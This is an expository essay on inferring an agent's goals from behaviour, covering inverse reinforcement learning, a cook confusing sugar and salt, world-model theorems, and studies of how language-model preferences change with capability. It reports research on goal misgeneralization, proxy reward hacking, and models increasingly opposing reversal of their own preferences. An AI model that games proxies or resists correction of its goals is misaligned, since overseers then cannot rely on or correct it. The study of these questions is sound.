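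An observer who assumes that an agent tends to get what it wants makes exactly the same predictions as one who reverses both the planner and the goal, and assumes that the agent wants the opposite and tends to fail. If having a goal only means being predictable in this way, no hidden fact makes one description true and the other false. We can still prefer the first because it is simpler. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* accepts that the evidence sometimes fails to settle what an animal believes, and calls Dennett's case for this "unanswerable", but leaves open how often it happens.

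### Goals beyond an agent's reach

Rajcic and Søgaard reject objective measures of goal-directedness because a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They think anyone who follows Dennett has to accept this. But Dennett himself calls belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", although he thinks only someone who takes the intentional stance can detect it.

Several of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples involve goals that an agent can't affect. If a mouse looks for cheese in a grid that contains none, every route is equally good, so a random walk counts as optimal. The maximum entropy measure would give any mouse in that grid a score of 0, even a starving one, so the score isn't evidence that the mouse doesn't want cheese. They then replace the mouse with a stone. Because the stone can't move, its behaviour also counts as optimal for getting cheese.

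These examples show that an agent's behaviour can't reveal a goal that the agent has no power to affect. An experimenter can still put cheese in the grid and see what the mouse does, so the examples don't show that whether the mouse wants cheese depends on who is observing it. No such test is possible for the stone. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that the method of Everitt and colleagues, which first measures what a system can do, might in theory handle the stone.

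In another example, two mice can both smell the cheese. If one mouse sees the other move away from the cheese, it has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The mouse faces the same problem as the observer, but its rival may be trying to mislead it. Each mouse may also have to consider what the other thinks it will do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out.

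Rajcic and Søgaard make a better case when they ask exactly what the mouse wants. It might want this piece of cheese or any piece, to eat it now or keep it for later, or just to stop being hungry. An experiment can separate any two of these goals if they lead to different behaviour. But however many experiments we run, someone can add a detail to the goal that none of them tested. This is a good reason to doubt that a mouse has one exact goal, but a weaker reason to doubt a broad claim, such as that it prefers cheese to pebbles, if it has chosen the cheese in a hundred different grids. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in suitable settings.

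### Assuming how agents err

An observer who knows the planner can work backwards from behaviour to the goal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that every method of inverse reinforcement learning has to assume some relationship between behaviour and goal. Most methods assume that the agent is perfect or makes mistakes at random. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, for example, a gardener who waters the tomatoes 88 per cent of the time must value watering them ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2 units more than the alternative.

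Researchers can also assume the goal and infer the rest. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study by Anderson and colleagues of professional tennis players. The researchers assumed that players want to win the game and restricted the form their beliefs could take. They could then infer how the players thought the direction of a serve affected their chances.

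Even knowing the right planner doesn't identify the goal when actions have later consequences. Suppose a mouse presses a lever 88 per cent of the time because it opens a door to some cheese. Rawat and Rust show that one can always explain such behaviour exactly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability. The mouse then gets −0.13 for pressing the lever, −2.12 for leaving it alone and nothing for the cheese. But if the lever is disconnected from the door, a mouse that wants cheese will have no reason to press it, while one that likes pressing levers will carry on. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out, a better estimation method can't solve this, because both explanations predict the same data.

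Economists often fill the gap by assuming they know the reward for one action in every situation. For example, they might assume that a reader who gives up on a serial gets a reward of 0 from then on. If the assumption is wrong, the model will still fit the old behaviour but may fail when circumstances change.

People also make mistakes that aren't random. Suppose a smoker who wants to quit buys cigarettes on 95 days out of 100. If we assume her mistakes are random, we will infer that she values buying them about 2.9 units more than not buying them, and each week of data will make us more confident. Skalse and Abate found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that a very slightly wrong model of behaviour can lead to a very wrong reward function.

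Researchers have tried learning the planner from data instead of assuming it. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), this sometimes gave better results than assuming the wrong planner. But it required replacing an exact planner with an approximate, trainable one, and the harm from that change outweighed the benefit of learning.

### Testing agents in many environments

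An experimenter can also change an agent's surroundings. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes an agent that always takes the shortest path to a square x in a maze. It may want only x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y that it passes on the way. Moving the walls can show which is true. In one maze, the agent's route shows that y has some value. In another, it goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4.

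If the experimenter can design any environment at all, the whole reward function can be found in two stages.

1. Put the places in pairs and let the agent choose between the two in each pair. Keep the winners and repeat until only the best place is left. Find the worst place in the same way.
2. At every other place, offer the agent a choice between staying and a gamble that leads to either the best place or the worst. Adjust the odds until the agent is almost indifferent.

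The experimenter can test many places at once, so this takes few environments. With 1,024 places, ten environments are enough to find the best place and ten more to find the worst. Another seven are enough to find the value of every other place to within 0.01, on a scale where the worst is 0 and the best is 1. For agents that follow the exponential policy, Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments are enough to find the reward function up to an added constant, provided that actions have sufficiently different effects in each.

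Behaviour in a single environment can be very misleading about an agent's goal. Amin and Singh simulated mazes of 10 by 10 squares, with a reward of 10 on one square, 1 on five others and 0 elsewhere. Even with the best single maze they tried, the largest error in the estimated rewards was more than 5.

Amin and Singh's method would show whether the mouse wants cheese or likes pressing levers. It doesn't determine the scale or zero point of the reward function, but they regard these as a choice of units. It also can't identify an agent that values every outcome equally, because such an agent might do anything, including act as if it had a goal.

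The method's main weakness is that it assumes the agent always acts optimally. If an agent always did the worst thing for its goal, its behaviour in all 27 environments would suggest the opposite goal. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore treat unknown rationality as a separate source of ambiguity, which more environments won't necessarily remove.

Tests of varying difficulty can still help an observer distinguish goals from capability, even if the observer assumes only that agents seldom fail at easy tasks. A weak chess player who wants to win will usually take a checkmate in one move, while a strong player who wants to lose will avoid it. Harder positions can then show how skilled the player is. But a grandmaster who has taken a bribe and wants to hide it may take the easy checkmates and lose other games more subtly.

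### Looking inside the agent

Two agents that behave alike may still differ internally. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a full house of kings and tens. She can lose only if Bob has the two remaining tens, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want Bob's money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. She may instead want to charm him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. The two goals are exact opposites here, but both lead her to call.

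If Alice were a program, her code might settle the question. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below a half. But an observer would need to know what the variables stand for to interpret the code. A variable labelled "cards" might track something else, and the parts of a human brain don't have labels. An observer could also show her Bob's hand and see whether she calls when she is sure to win or when she is sure to lose, which would indicate what she wants. This still assumes that she understands the rules and acts on what she sees.

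Rajcic and Søgaard tried to identify the goals of much simpler systems from their weights. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two sorting tasks, then trained other programs to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These programs did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that networks can implement the same goal in such different ways that their weights share no common sign of it. This is weak evidence about agents, because a network that sorts points into two groups hardly has a goal. The programs may also have been unsuited to reading weights, as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge.

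A more informative test is to change something inside the system and observe the effect. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests of this kind to distinguish systems that store a goal from those that only appear to have one. Two planners can differ only in what they would do with another goal, which an observer may never see. If reversing a chess program's stored scores makes it play to lose, its planner doesn't ignore its goal. This test is easy to run on a chess program because its scores are in a known place, but it is much harder to run on a language model, as the GPT-OSS-20B study showed.

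Even successful editing doesn't fully settle whether a system is trying to maximise or minimise a stored number. Engineers often write programs that pick the option with the lowest number, which they call a cost. People take such a program to be minimising costs, rather than trying to maximise them and failing, because they assume that the outcome a competent system reliably brings about is its goal. Dennett starts from the same assumption of rationality.

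Part of a goal may also lie outside the agent. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. A perfect reading of its brain might reveal an interest in yellow things and nothing about cheese. An experimenter would still have to offer the mouse a yellow ball to learn whether it would be content with one.

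## Whether limits only weaken an agent or also change its direction

Suppose a cook wants sugar and has three unlabelled jars, one each of sugar, salt and coffee. She values the sugar at 1 and the other two at 0. She can recognise coffee by its colour, but sugar and salt look the same to her. If she always avoids the coffee, she will take salt half the time, whereas a cook choosing blindfold would take it a third of the time. If limits only weakened an agent's pursuit of its goal, her behaviour would lie between the blindfold cook's and a perfect cook's, so she would take salt less often than the blindfold cook, but she takes it more often.

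### The cook's behaviour as an arrow

The cook can't make sugar more likely than salt. Any probability she moves to the two white jars splits equally between them, so it gives her 0.5 on average. So however hard she tries, she follows the exponential policy for U′ = (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead of the one for U.

To compare U and U′ as arrows, we subtract each one's average from its entries. U becomes (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), with length 0.82, and U′ becomes (1/6, 1/6, −1/3), with length 0.41. The products of their matching entries add up to 1/6. Dividing this by the product of the two lengths, 1/3, gives the cosine of the angle between the arrows, 0.5. The cook's poor eyesight therefore halves the arrow's length and turns it by 60 degrees.

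| Cook | β | Sugar | Salt | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises every jar, in a hurry | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Recognises every jar, takes care | 3 | 0.91 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Confuses sugar and salt, takes care | 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Confuses sugar and salt, unlimited effort | ∞ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The cooks in the top and bottom rows take sugar equally often, but the one in the bottom row takes salt twice as often. No value of β would make them behave alike, because a cook who acts on U always takes salt and coffee equally often.

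Averaging over options that an agent can't tell apart is a projection, so it multiplies the arrow's length by the cosine of the angle the arrow turns through. Any averaging that shortens the arrow therefore also turns it, but never by more than 90 degrees. So as long as the averages are accurate, the agent never does worse than it would by default.

Inaccurate averages can do more harm. Suppose coffee is worth 0.2 to the cook, and the only white jar she has ever opened contained salt. She concludes that both white jars are worthless and acts on utilities of (0, 0, 0.2), which are 109 degrees from her real utilities of (1, 0, 0.2). Choosing at random would get her 0.4 on average, but the more carefully she chooses, the closer her average falls to 0.2.

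*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar angle to compare reward functions. The angle is zero only when two functions rank every policy in the same order. Karwowski and colleagues study systems that maximise a proxy, which stands in for the true reward their designers want. If the angle is below 90 degrees, pursuing the proxy almost always increases the true reward at first, but pursuing the proxy harder can then reduce the true reward. This later fall occurred in 19.3 per cent of the cases they simulated, which included grids, trees and randomly generated environments.

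The same thing can happen with three jars. Suppose the cook's real utilities are (1, 0.2, 0), but she overrates salt and acts on (0.9, 1, 0), an error of 54 degrees. Her average real utility rises from 0.40 at β = 0 to 0.53 at β = 3, because she avoids coffee more often. It then falls to 0.30 at β = 20 and approaches 0.2 as β grows further, because she chooses salt more reliably. The harm from a fixed error in direction therefore depends on the agent's magnitude.

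### Habit as a second direction

Limited computation can also change an agent's direction if its default policy isn't uniform. An example is the agent whose default policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and who wants the second. On the log-ratio measure, its behaviour is the sum of an arrow for its default policy and an arrow for its goal, and β multiplies only the goal's arrow. The table gives the angle between the arrows for the agent's behaviour and its goal, both drawn from the uniform policy.

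| β | Probability of the second action | Angle between behaviour and goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 120° |
| 1 | 0.23 | 91° |
| 3 | 0.69 | 43° |
| 10 | over 0.99 | 11° |

A defender of the original argument can instead start the arrow from the agent's habit, as Ortega and Braun do, and the angle is then zero at every β above 0. This is consistent, but it weakens the claim, because an observer then has to know a busy agent's habits as well as its goal to predict which action it will take.

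Some defaults can block a goal completely. Researchers in reinforcement learning often penalise a system for departing from a reference policy, which then acts as its default. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) again gives the exponential policy as the best one under this penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this policy as preserving the base policy "while exponentially tilting it by the reward". If the reference policy gives an action zero probability, the exponential policy does too, because it multiplies that zero by a number. An agent that wants only that action will behave as if it had no goal, whatever its β.

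The argument also assumes that the default is the same whatever the goal. *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* (Lai and Gershman, 2024) describes a model in which this is false. A person in the model has limited memory and can't keep a separate rule for every situation, so they default to the actions they take most often across all situations. Those actions depend on what the person has been trying to get.

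In one example, a person sees one of three images and presses one of three keys. The first key is right for two of the images and the second for the other. If the images are equally common and β is below about 0.69, the best policy is to ignore the images and always press the first key. At β = 1, the person still presses the first key 69 per cent of the time when the second is right. With a uniform default and the same β, they would press the right key 58 per cent of the time and each wrong key 21 per cent.

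Lai and Gershman tested the model on 200 people, who learned from feedback which keys to press. As the model predicts, people leaned towards the keys they pressed most often overall. This bias was stronger when they had more to remember or less time to answer. Models in which people had no reason to simplify their policies didn't fit the results.

Someone who always presses the first key is wrong every time the third image appears, but is right two thirds of the time overall and may be earning as much as their memory allows. The memory limit only reduces their success over the whole task, but it changes their direction when the third image appears.

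*Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* gives another reason for having defaults. A planner has to predict its own later choices to choose a first step, and this is much easier if it assumes that it will act roughly as usual. That assumption also biases it towards familiar actions. The paper uses this bias to explain the Stroop effect, in which people trying to name the ink colour of a word such as "red" find it hard not to read the word.

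Psychologists identify habits by whether they persist when what a person wants changes. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, reviewed experiments in which a cue associated with a reward prompts people or animals to make the response that earns it. Making the reward slightly less attractive, for example by letting people eat their fill of a food, didn't weaken the cue's effect, but making it thoroughly unattractive did.

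The exponential policy partly explains this. Suppose a cue gives crisps a default probability of 0.8 and nuts 0.2, and β is 2. If crisps become worth 0.5 less than nuts, the person still chooses them 60 per cent of the time. If they become worth 1 less, the figure falls to 35 per cent. But the formula predicts that even a slight loss of value has some effect, and the review found none.

### What the stored goal settles

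The best reply to the sugar example is that the cook's goal hasn't changed. If somebody labels the jars, she will take sugar straight away, without having to learn to like it. Bostrom's caveat about memory isn't relevant either, because she can easily store her goal and her eyesight only stops her from acting on it.

This is right about what she wants, but it doesn't show that her goal alone sets her direction. She ranks sugar above salt, but her behaviour is aimed at white powder. If "goal" means the stored ranking, it is independent of her limits but doesn't fully determine which outcomes she pushes towards. If "goal" means what her behaviour is aimed at, it does determine those outcomes, but it changes when her eyesight improves. The original argument requires a goal that is independent of her limits and also determines the outcomes she pushes towards, and for this cook no single meaning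 of "goal" satisfies both conditions.

Defenders therefore have to define a goal as the stored ranking and accept that an agent's direction also depends on something other than its goal. Critics who say that limits change an agent's goal have to define the goal by behaviour, but critics who say only that limits change its direction can accept either definition.

It's harder to say what an agent has stored when it has never drawn the distinction. A child who knows only "white powder" might value it at 0.5. When he learns that there are two kinds, his old value is compatible with (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and every other pair of values for the white powders that averages 0.5. Labelling the jars reveals the cook's goal, but the child still has to choose among these values, and his goal doesn't determine which.

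De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this kind of problem an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of states and objects in its model of the world. De Blanc imagines an agent that wants to keep a region at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, its utility function no longer applies to anything in the model.

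In De Blanc's solution, the agent translates between its old and new models. It looks for a map φ that assigns each new state to one or more old states, with probabilities, and values the new state at the average utility of those old states, weighted by those probabilities. To find φ, it also looks for a map from old states to new ones, and adjusts both maps until each model, after translation, predicts nearly the same movements and sensations as the other.

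In de Blanc's example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four squares, then discovers that there are five. The best map that de Blanc's program found matches each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, and divides the new middle square almost equally between the two old middle squares. The agent therefore still wants to stand only at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

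A different goal would have translated less neatly. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second square from the left, the same map would give that square a value of 1 and the middle square, which didn't exist in the old model, about 0.5. De Blanc admits that the method is ad hoc and impractical for large models. His program also found several different maps, depending on where its search began, so two agents with the same old goal might end up with different new ones.

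### Concepts that favour some goals

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues that limits on what a system can represent have a direction of their own. In his terms, a system's vocabulary is the set of statements it can use, such as all statements about a particular computer. The vocabulary defines an "abstraction layer", a window onto part of the world. Bennett writes that this layer restricts how intelligently the system can behave and can also be "goal directed" in the way a task is.

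Bennett judges a vocabulary partly by how general a correct rule it allows. A robot that registers colour can learn to pick red tomatoes, while one that registers only position can learn to pick from the places where ripe tomatoes were last week, which may now be empty. In Bennett's theory, the most intelligent system has a vocabulary that permits the most general correct rule and a learner that finds it. But finite resources restrict the vocabulary, and a very large vocabulary can make tasks too hard to compute. A shortage of memory or time can therefore change an agent's direction indirectly, by forcing it to treat different things as the same.

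Bennett, though, uses "goal directed" to mean only that some outputs are correct and others are not. Sugar, salt and coffee can each be marked correct or incorrect, which gives eight possible goals. An agent that can't tell sugar from salt can represent only the four that treat them alike. Its vocabulary therefore restricts which directions it can take but doesn't favour any of the four that remain, so the agent still needs a goal to choose among them.

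Bennett also objects to treating software as a mind separate from its hardware, because what a program does depends on the machine that interprets it. If a program that outputs 1 to turn left is connected to a robot that turns right when it receives 1, the robot turns right even though the code is unchanged. A stored goal therefore determines an agent's direction only in combination with the parts that connect the agent to the world.

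### How much a general agent must know

If coarse concepts turn an agent's behaviour away from its goal, it matters how coarse a capable agent's concepts can be. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works.

Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability P, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the state it is in and always responds to the same goal and history with the same action. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then open the cupboard", or a choice between several sequences. Two numbers describe the agent's ability:

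- The depth n is the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence that the agent can handle.
- The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, it achieves every goal up to depth n with at least 90 per cent of the highest possible probability.

From the agent's choices alone, an observer can then estimate every P with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

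For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 when n is 11, 0.07 when n is 101 and 0.02 when n is 1,001.

In the proof, an observer gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose a door opens on 70 per cent of pushes. The observer tells the agent to press a red button if it will aim for at most k openings in ten pushes, and a blue one if it will aim for more than k. An ideal agent presses blue when k is 6, because more than six openings is the likelier result, and red when k is 7. The observer can infer from this switch that the door opens about seven times in ten, whether or not anybody taught the agent that fact.

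A cook who can't tell sugar from salt doesn't meet these conditions. If her goal is to take sugar ten times in a row, she will succeed on average once in 1,024 attempts, while a cook with good eyesight could succeed every time. With a failure rate over 0.999, the formula gives no useful limit on her ignorance. Agents that are reliable at long and varied tasks can have much less of this kind of confusion, so the original argument is closer to true for them.

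But even reliable agents can be badly wrong about rare events. If the true probability P is 0.001, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error can be nearly 0.005, or five times P. An agent could do well on everything in the test and still ignore a danger that occurs once in a thousand tries.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the next state can be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. It only has to know which action is most likely to bring about each result. Their theorem about general agents shows that such an agent's policy contains enough information for someone to reconstruct a world model, but not that the agent uses a model to plan.

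In experiments with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions. Richens and colleagues still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below 0.5, and to agents that don't see the whole state. But the goals must still concern the real state of the world. If they concern only what the agent observes, an ideal agent may know almost nothing about the state behind its observations. A heating system whose goal is a thermometer reading of 20 degrees can succeed perfectly by warming the thermometer, whereas one whose goal is a room at 20 degrees has to represent how the reading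 differs from the room's temperature. Whether a coarse representation diverts an agent from its goal therefore depends on what the goal is about.

### The size of a goal

The biologist Michael Levin treats scale in space and time as part of a goal. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), he compares agents by their "cognitive light cone", the most distant events in space and time that they can measure and try to influence. A tick has little memory and responds only to what is next to it. A dog remembers a good deal, but nobody can make it care about what will happen several miles away or in two weeks. People can plan decades ahead, and some worry about the eventual death of the sun.

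The size of an agent's goals resembles magnitude, but it differs from skill. *Mind Everywhere* (Levin and Resnik, 2026) lists three separate parts of a self: the space of options in which it acts, the light cone that gives the size of its goals, and its competence at moving through that space. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* also distinguishes between how far an agent's care extends and which physical states it can reach. For example, someone who worries about the sun has an enormous light cone but can't affect the sun.

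If each year's harvest has its own axis, the size of a goal, meaning the number of years it covers, becomes part of its direction. A gardener who cares only about this year has the goal (1, 0, …, 0), while one who cares equally about the next ten years has (1, 1, …, 1). The cosine of the angle between these goals is 1/√10, or about 0.32, so the angle is about 72 degrees. Short foresight changes the direction of behaviour, as poor eyesight does. If the second gardener can't foresee anything beyond this year, her behaviour turns 72 degrees to point the same way as the first gardener's, and her arrow shrinks to 32 per cent of its former length.

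Levin's main biological example is cancer. Healthy cells exchange electrical signals with their neighbours and work together to maintain an organ. In Levin's account, a cell that loses this connection treats the rest of the body as its surroundings, multiplies, and moves to wherever it can grow best. Experiments on tadpoles support a role for these signals in cancer. Changing the voltage of certain cells made pigment cells spread like a cancer in genetically normal animals, and the opposite change prevented human cancer genes from causing tumours.

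This looks like a limit on information changing what a cell aims at. But Levin thinks healthy and cancerous cells are equally selfish and differ only in the size of the self they protect. On that description, losing signals changes what counts as the self, while the goal of protecting it stays the same. The behavioural goal does change, from maintaining an organ to multiplying. This behavioural meaning suits Levin's theory better, because he defines goals as states that a feedback system works to maintain. It is also hard to see what would count as a cell's stored ranking apart from the states it maintains.

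### Amending the argument

The claim that limits set only the scale survives for energy, time and computation, as long as the agent's habits and concepts stay fixed and the arrow starts from its habits. It fails for limits on representation. A more accurate formula is

p(x) = p₀(x) exp(βU′(x)) / Z,

where p₀ is the default policy and U′ is the agent's utility function after averaging over the options it can't tell apart. The goal still determines which of the available directions the agent takes, and β still determines how far it goes. But its concepts determine which directions are available, and its habits determine where it starts.

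More computation, meaning a higher β, makes habit matter less and turns behaviour towards the agent's goal, unless the default rules out an action entirely. But it can't correct an error caused by missing information. The cook's arrow stays 60 degrees from her goal at every β unless she gets a way to tell the jars apart.

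## Whether goals change as trained AI systems become more capable

Poor eyesight led the cook away from sugar, but she still wanted it. In a system that learns, the goals themselves might also change as the system becomes more capable, and researchers can look for this in AI models.

Suppose a laboratory trains ten systems to pursue ten different goals, then makes them all more capable by the same method. If goals are independent of capability, each system keeps its goal, and the angles between the ten goals stay the same. If goals drift, as Taylor expects, each one changes, but the ten stay far apart. If goals converge, the angles shrink, and eventually anyone who knows that a system is highly capable can roughly predict its goal.

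Most of the evidence comes instead from models that companies had already trained, often on similar text. Several studies measure how consistent a model's choices are, but this doesn't distinguish the three predictions well, because a system may become more consistent either by revising conflicting preferences or by making fewer random mistakes in pursuing a goal it always had.

### Skilled agents with the wrong goal

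Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an agent can keep its skill in new surroundings but use it to pursue the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin.

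The agent's score can hide this failure. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the changed levels, but a baseline agent did so in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

In the original training levels, "run right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward, so the reward did not favour the intended goal. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The agent had learned to play well from the varied obstacles, but it learned to pursue the coin only when the coin's position also varied.

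In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one during training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent acted as if keys were valuable in themselves, going out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were now useless.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of these agents, a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in the top right-hand corner of mazes. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Using three distances, including the one between the cheese and the corner, the researchers correctly predicted whether the network would reach the cheese in 82.4 per cent of cases, compared with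 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would. The network therefore seemed to have at least two goals, and its surroundings helped determine which one it followed.

Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network tracked the cheese's location. Raising just one of the 32,768 activations at that stage, in one of those 11 channels, often sent the network towards the corresponding part of the maze. The network still found its way through the passages, so the edit changed its target and left much of its skill intact. But some places were hard to send it to, and moving the cheese worked better than any edit.

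These experiments show that skill and target can vary separately in a trained network, but not whether the target would have changed if the network had become more capable.

### Whether preferences become more consistent and more alike

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compared 23 language models of very different sizes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer. They asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, because some models tend to pick whichever option is labelled "A". They then calculated the utilities that best predicted each model's choices.

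Mazeika and colleagues found that models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had more consistent preferences. The largest models' choices among three outcomes formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random choices. Larger models also acted on their rankings more often when answering open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest named their top-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time.

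The models' utilities also became more alike, but a reduction in random error could produce some of this pattern without any change in the models' goals. Suppose every model has the same underlying utilities, and its measured utilities are those plus independent errors. If the errors have the same variance as the underlying utilities, the cosine between two models' measured utilities will be about 0.5. If the errors have only a ninth of that variance, it will be about 0.9.

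Mazeika and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the models learned from overlapping text. If so, the models may be converging on something in that text, and models that learned equally well from very different text might converge on something else.

Some preferences changed in content as well as consistency. More capable models gave lower rankings to outcomes that gave AI coercive power. They were also more opposed to having their own preferences reversed in the future, particularly their strong ones. A system that acted on this opposition would resist drift, but the models only compared descriptions and had no opportunity to act.

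In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start work on whichever task they chose. The models chose between questions to answer in one experiment and between professional tasks from a collection called GDPval in another. The researchers cut off work on the longer GDPval tasks after 300 tokens, without warning the models beforehand.

More capable models again made fewer cyclic choices. For questions, the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67, and −0.60 after Wang and colleagues excluded models that strongly tended to pick one position. For professional work, the correlation was only −0.25 across 13 models after the same exclusion, which could easily be chance. Some of the apparent gain in consistency may come from more capable models being less prone to choose by position.

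The models agreed more about types of question, where the typical rank correlation between two models was about 0.79, than about sectors of work, where it was about 0.5 to 0.6. Stronger models tended to agree with other strong models, and weaker ones with other weak ones, as one would expect if preferences change with capability. But Wang and colleagues point out that the two groups may also have been trained differently.

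When the models could write about anything, 84 per cent of their essays had a contemplative tone. But when they had tools and free time, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. How similar the models were therefore depended on what the researchers let them do.

Models can also agree without sharing a goal. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to choose single words where many answers were equally good. For one prompt, "oak" made up 95 per cent of the answers. Models that avoided the most popular answer usually chose the same second one. For example, "mustard" made up 91 per cent of the condiments other than ketchup.

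The census found the most conformity in assistants with heavy post-training, in which developers shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conformist with successive releases, but the fifth generation of Claude reversed the trend. So newer models don't always give more conventional answers, even if they are generally more capable.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found a similar pattern in measured values. Highly capable models nearly all had the same extreme profile, while smaller or less thoroughly aligned models were spread over three profiles. Because the study groups small size with less mature alignment, it can't show which accounts for the difference. The highly capable models still varied in their distance from the human average, from 0.536 to 1.505.

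### Whether a ranking motivates a model

A model's consistent ranking of outcomes might show only that it answers questions about rankings consistently. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first measured each model's preferences over outcomes such as saving people from different countries, and the resulting utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for testing.

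They then asked the models to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked this outcome highly for half the entries and low for the other half. Other language models judged the entries in pairs without seeing the promises.

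The models did not write better when they had more to gain, as they should have if the rankings worked as goals. The entries with the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than a competition with no stated outcome. The models could have done better, because urging them to make an effort produced the better entry 76.8 per cent of the time. Urging worked in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task.

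The models may not have believed in the sponsor, though they didn't ignore the promises altogether, since promises of harmful outcomes made their work worse. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the rankings don't motivate models the way equivalent preferences might motivate an animal. They didn't test the most advanced models, and a ranking that has no effect on the quality of an essay might still affect which of two actions a model takes.

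*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from models' choices between actions with uncertain results described the models' later actions much better than the models' stated preferences did. Evidence that stated rankings become more alike is therefore only weak evidence that goals do.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied models' mistakes instead of their preferences. They wanted to know whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. To find out, they divided each model's error into two parts:

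error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it due to bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, but its answers average 10, so all of its error is due to variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". This share can rise even as a model's total error falls. If bias² falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, the total error falls from 10 to 2, but error-incoherence rises from 20 to 50 per cent.

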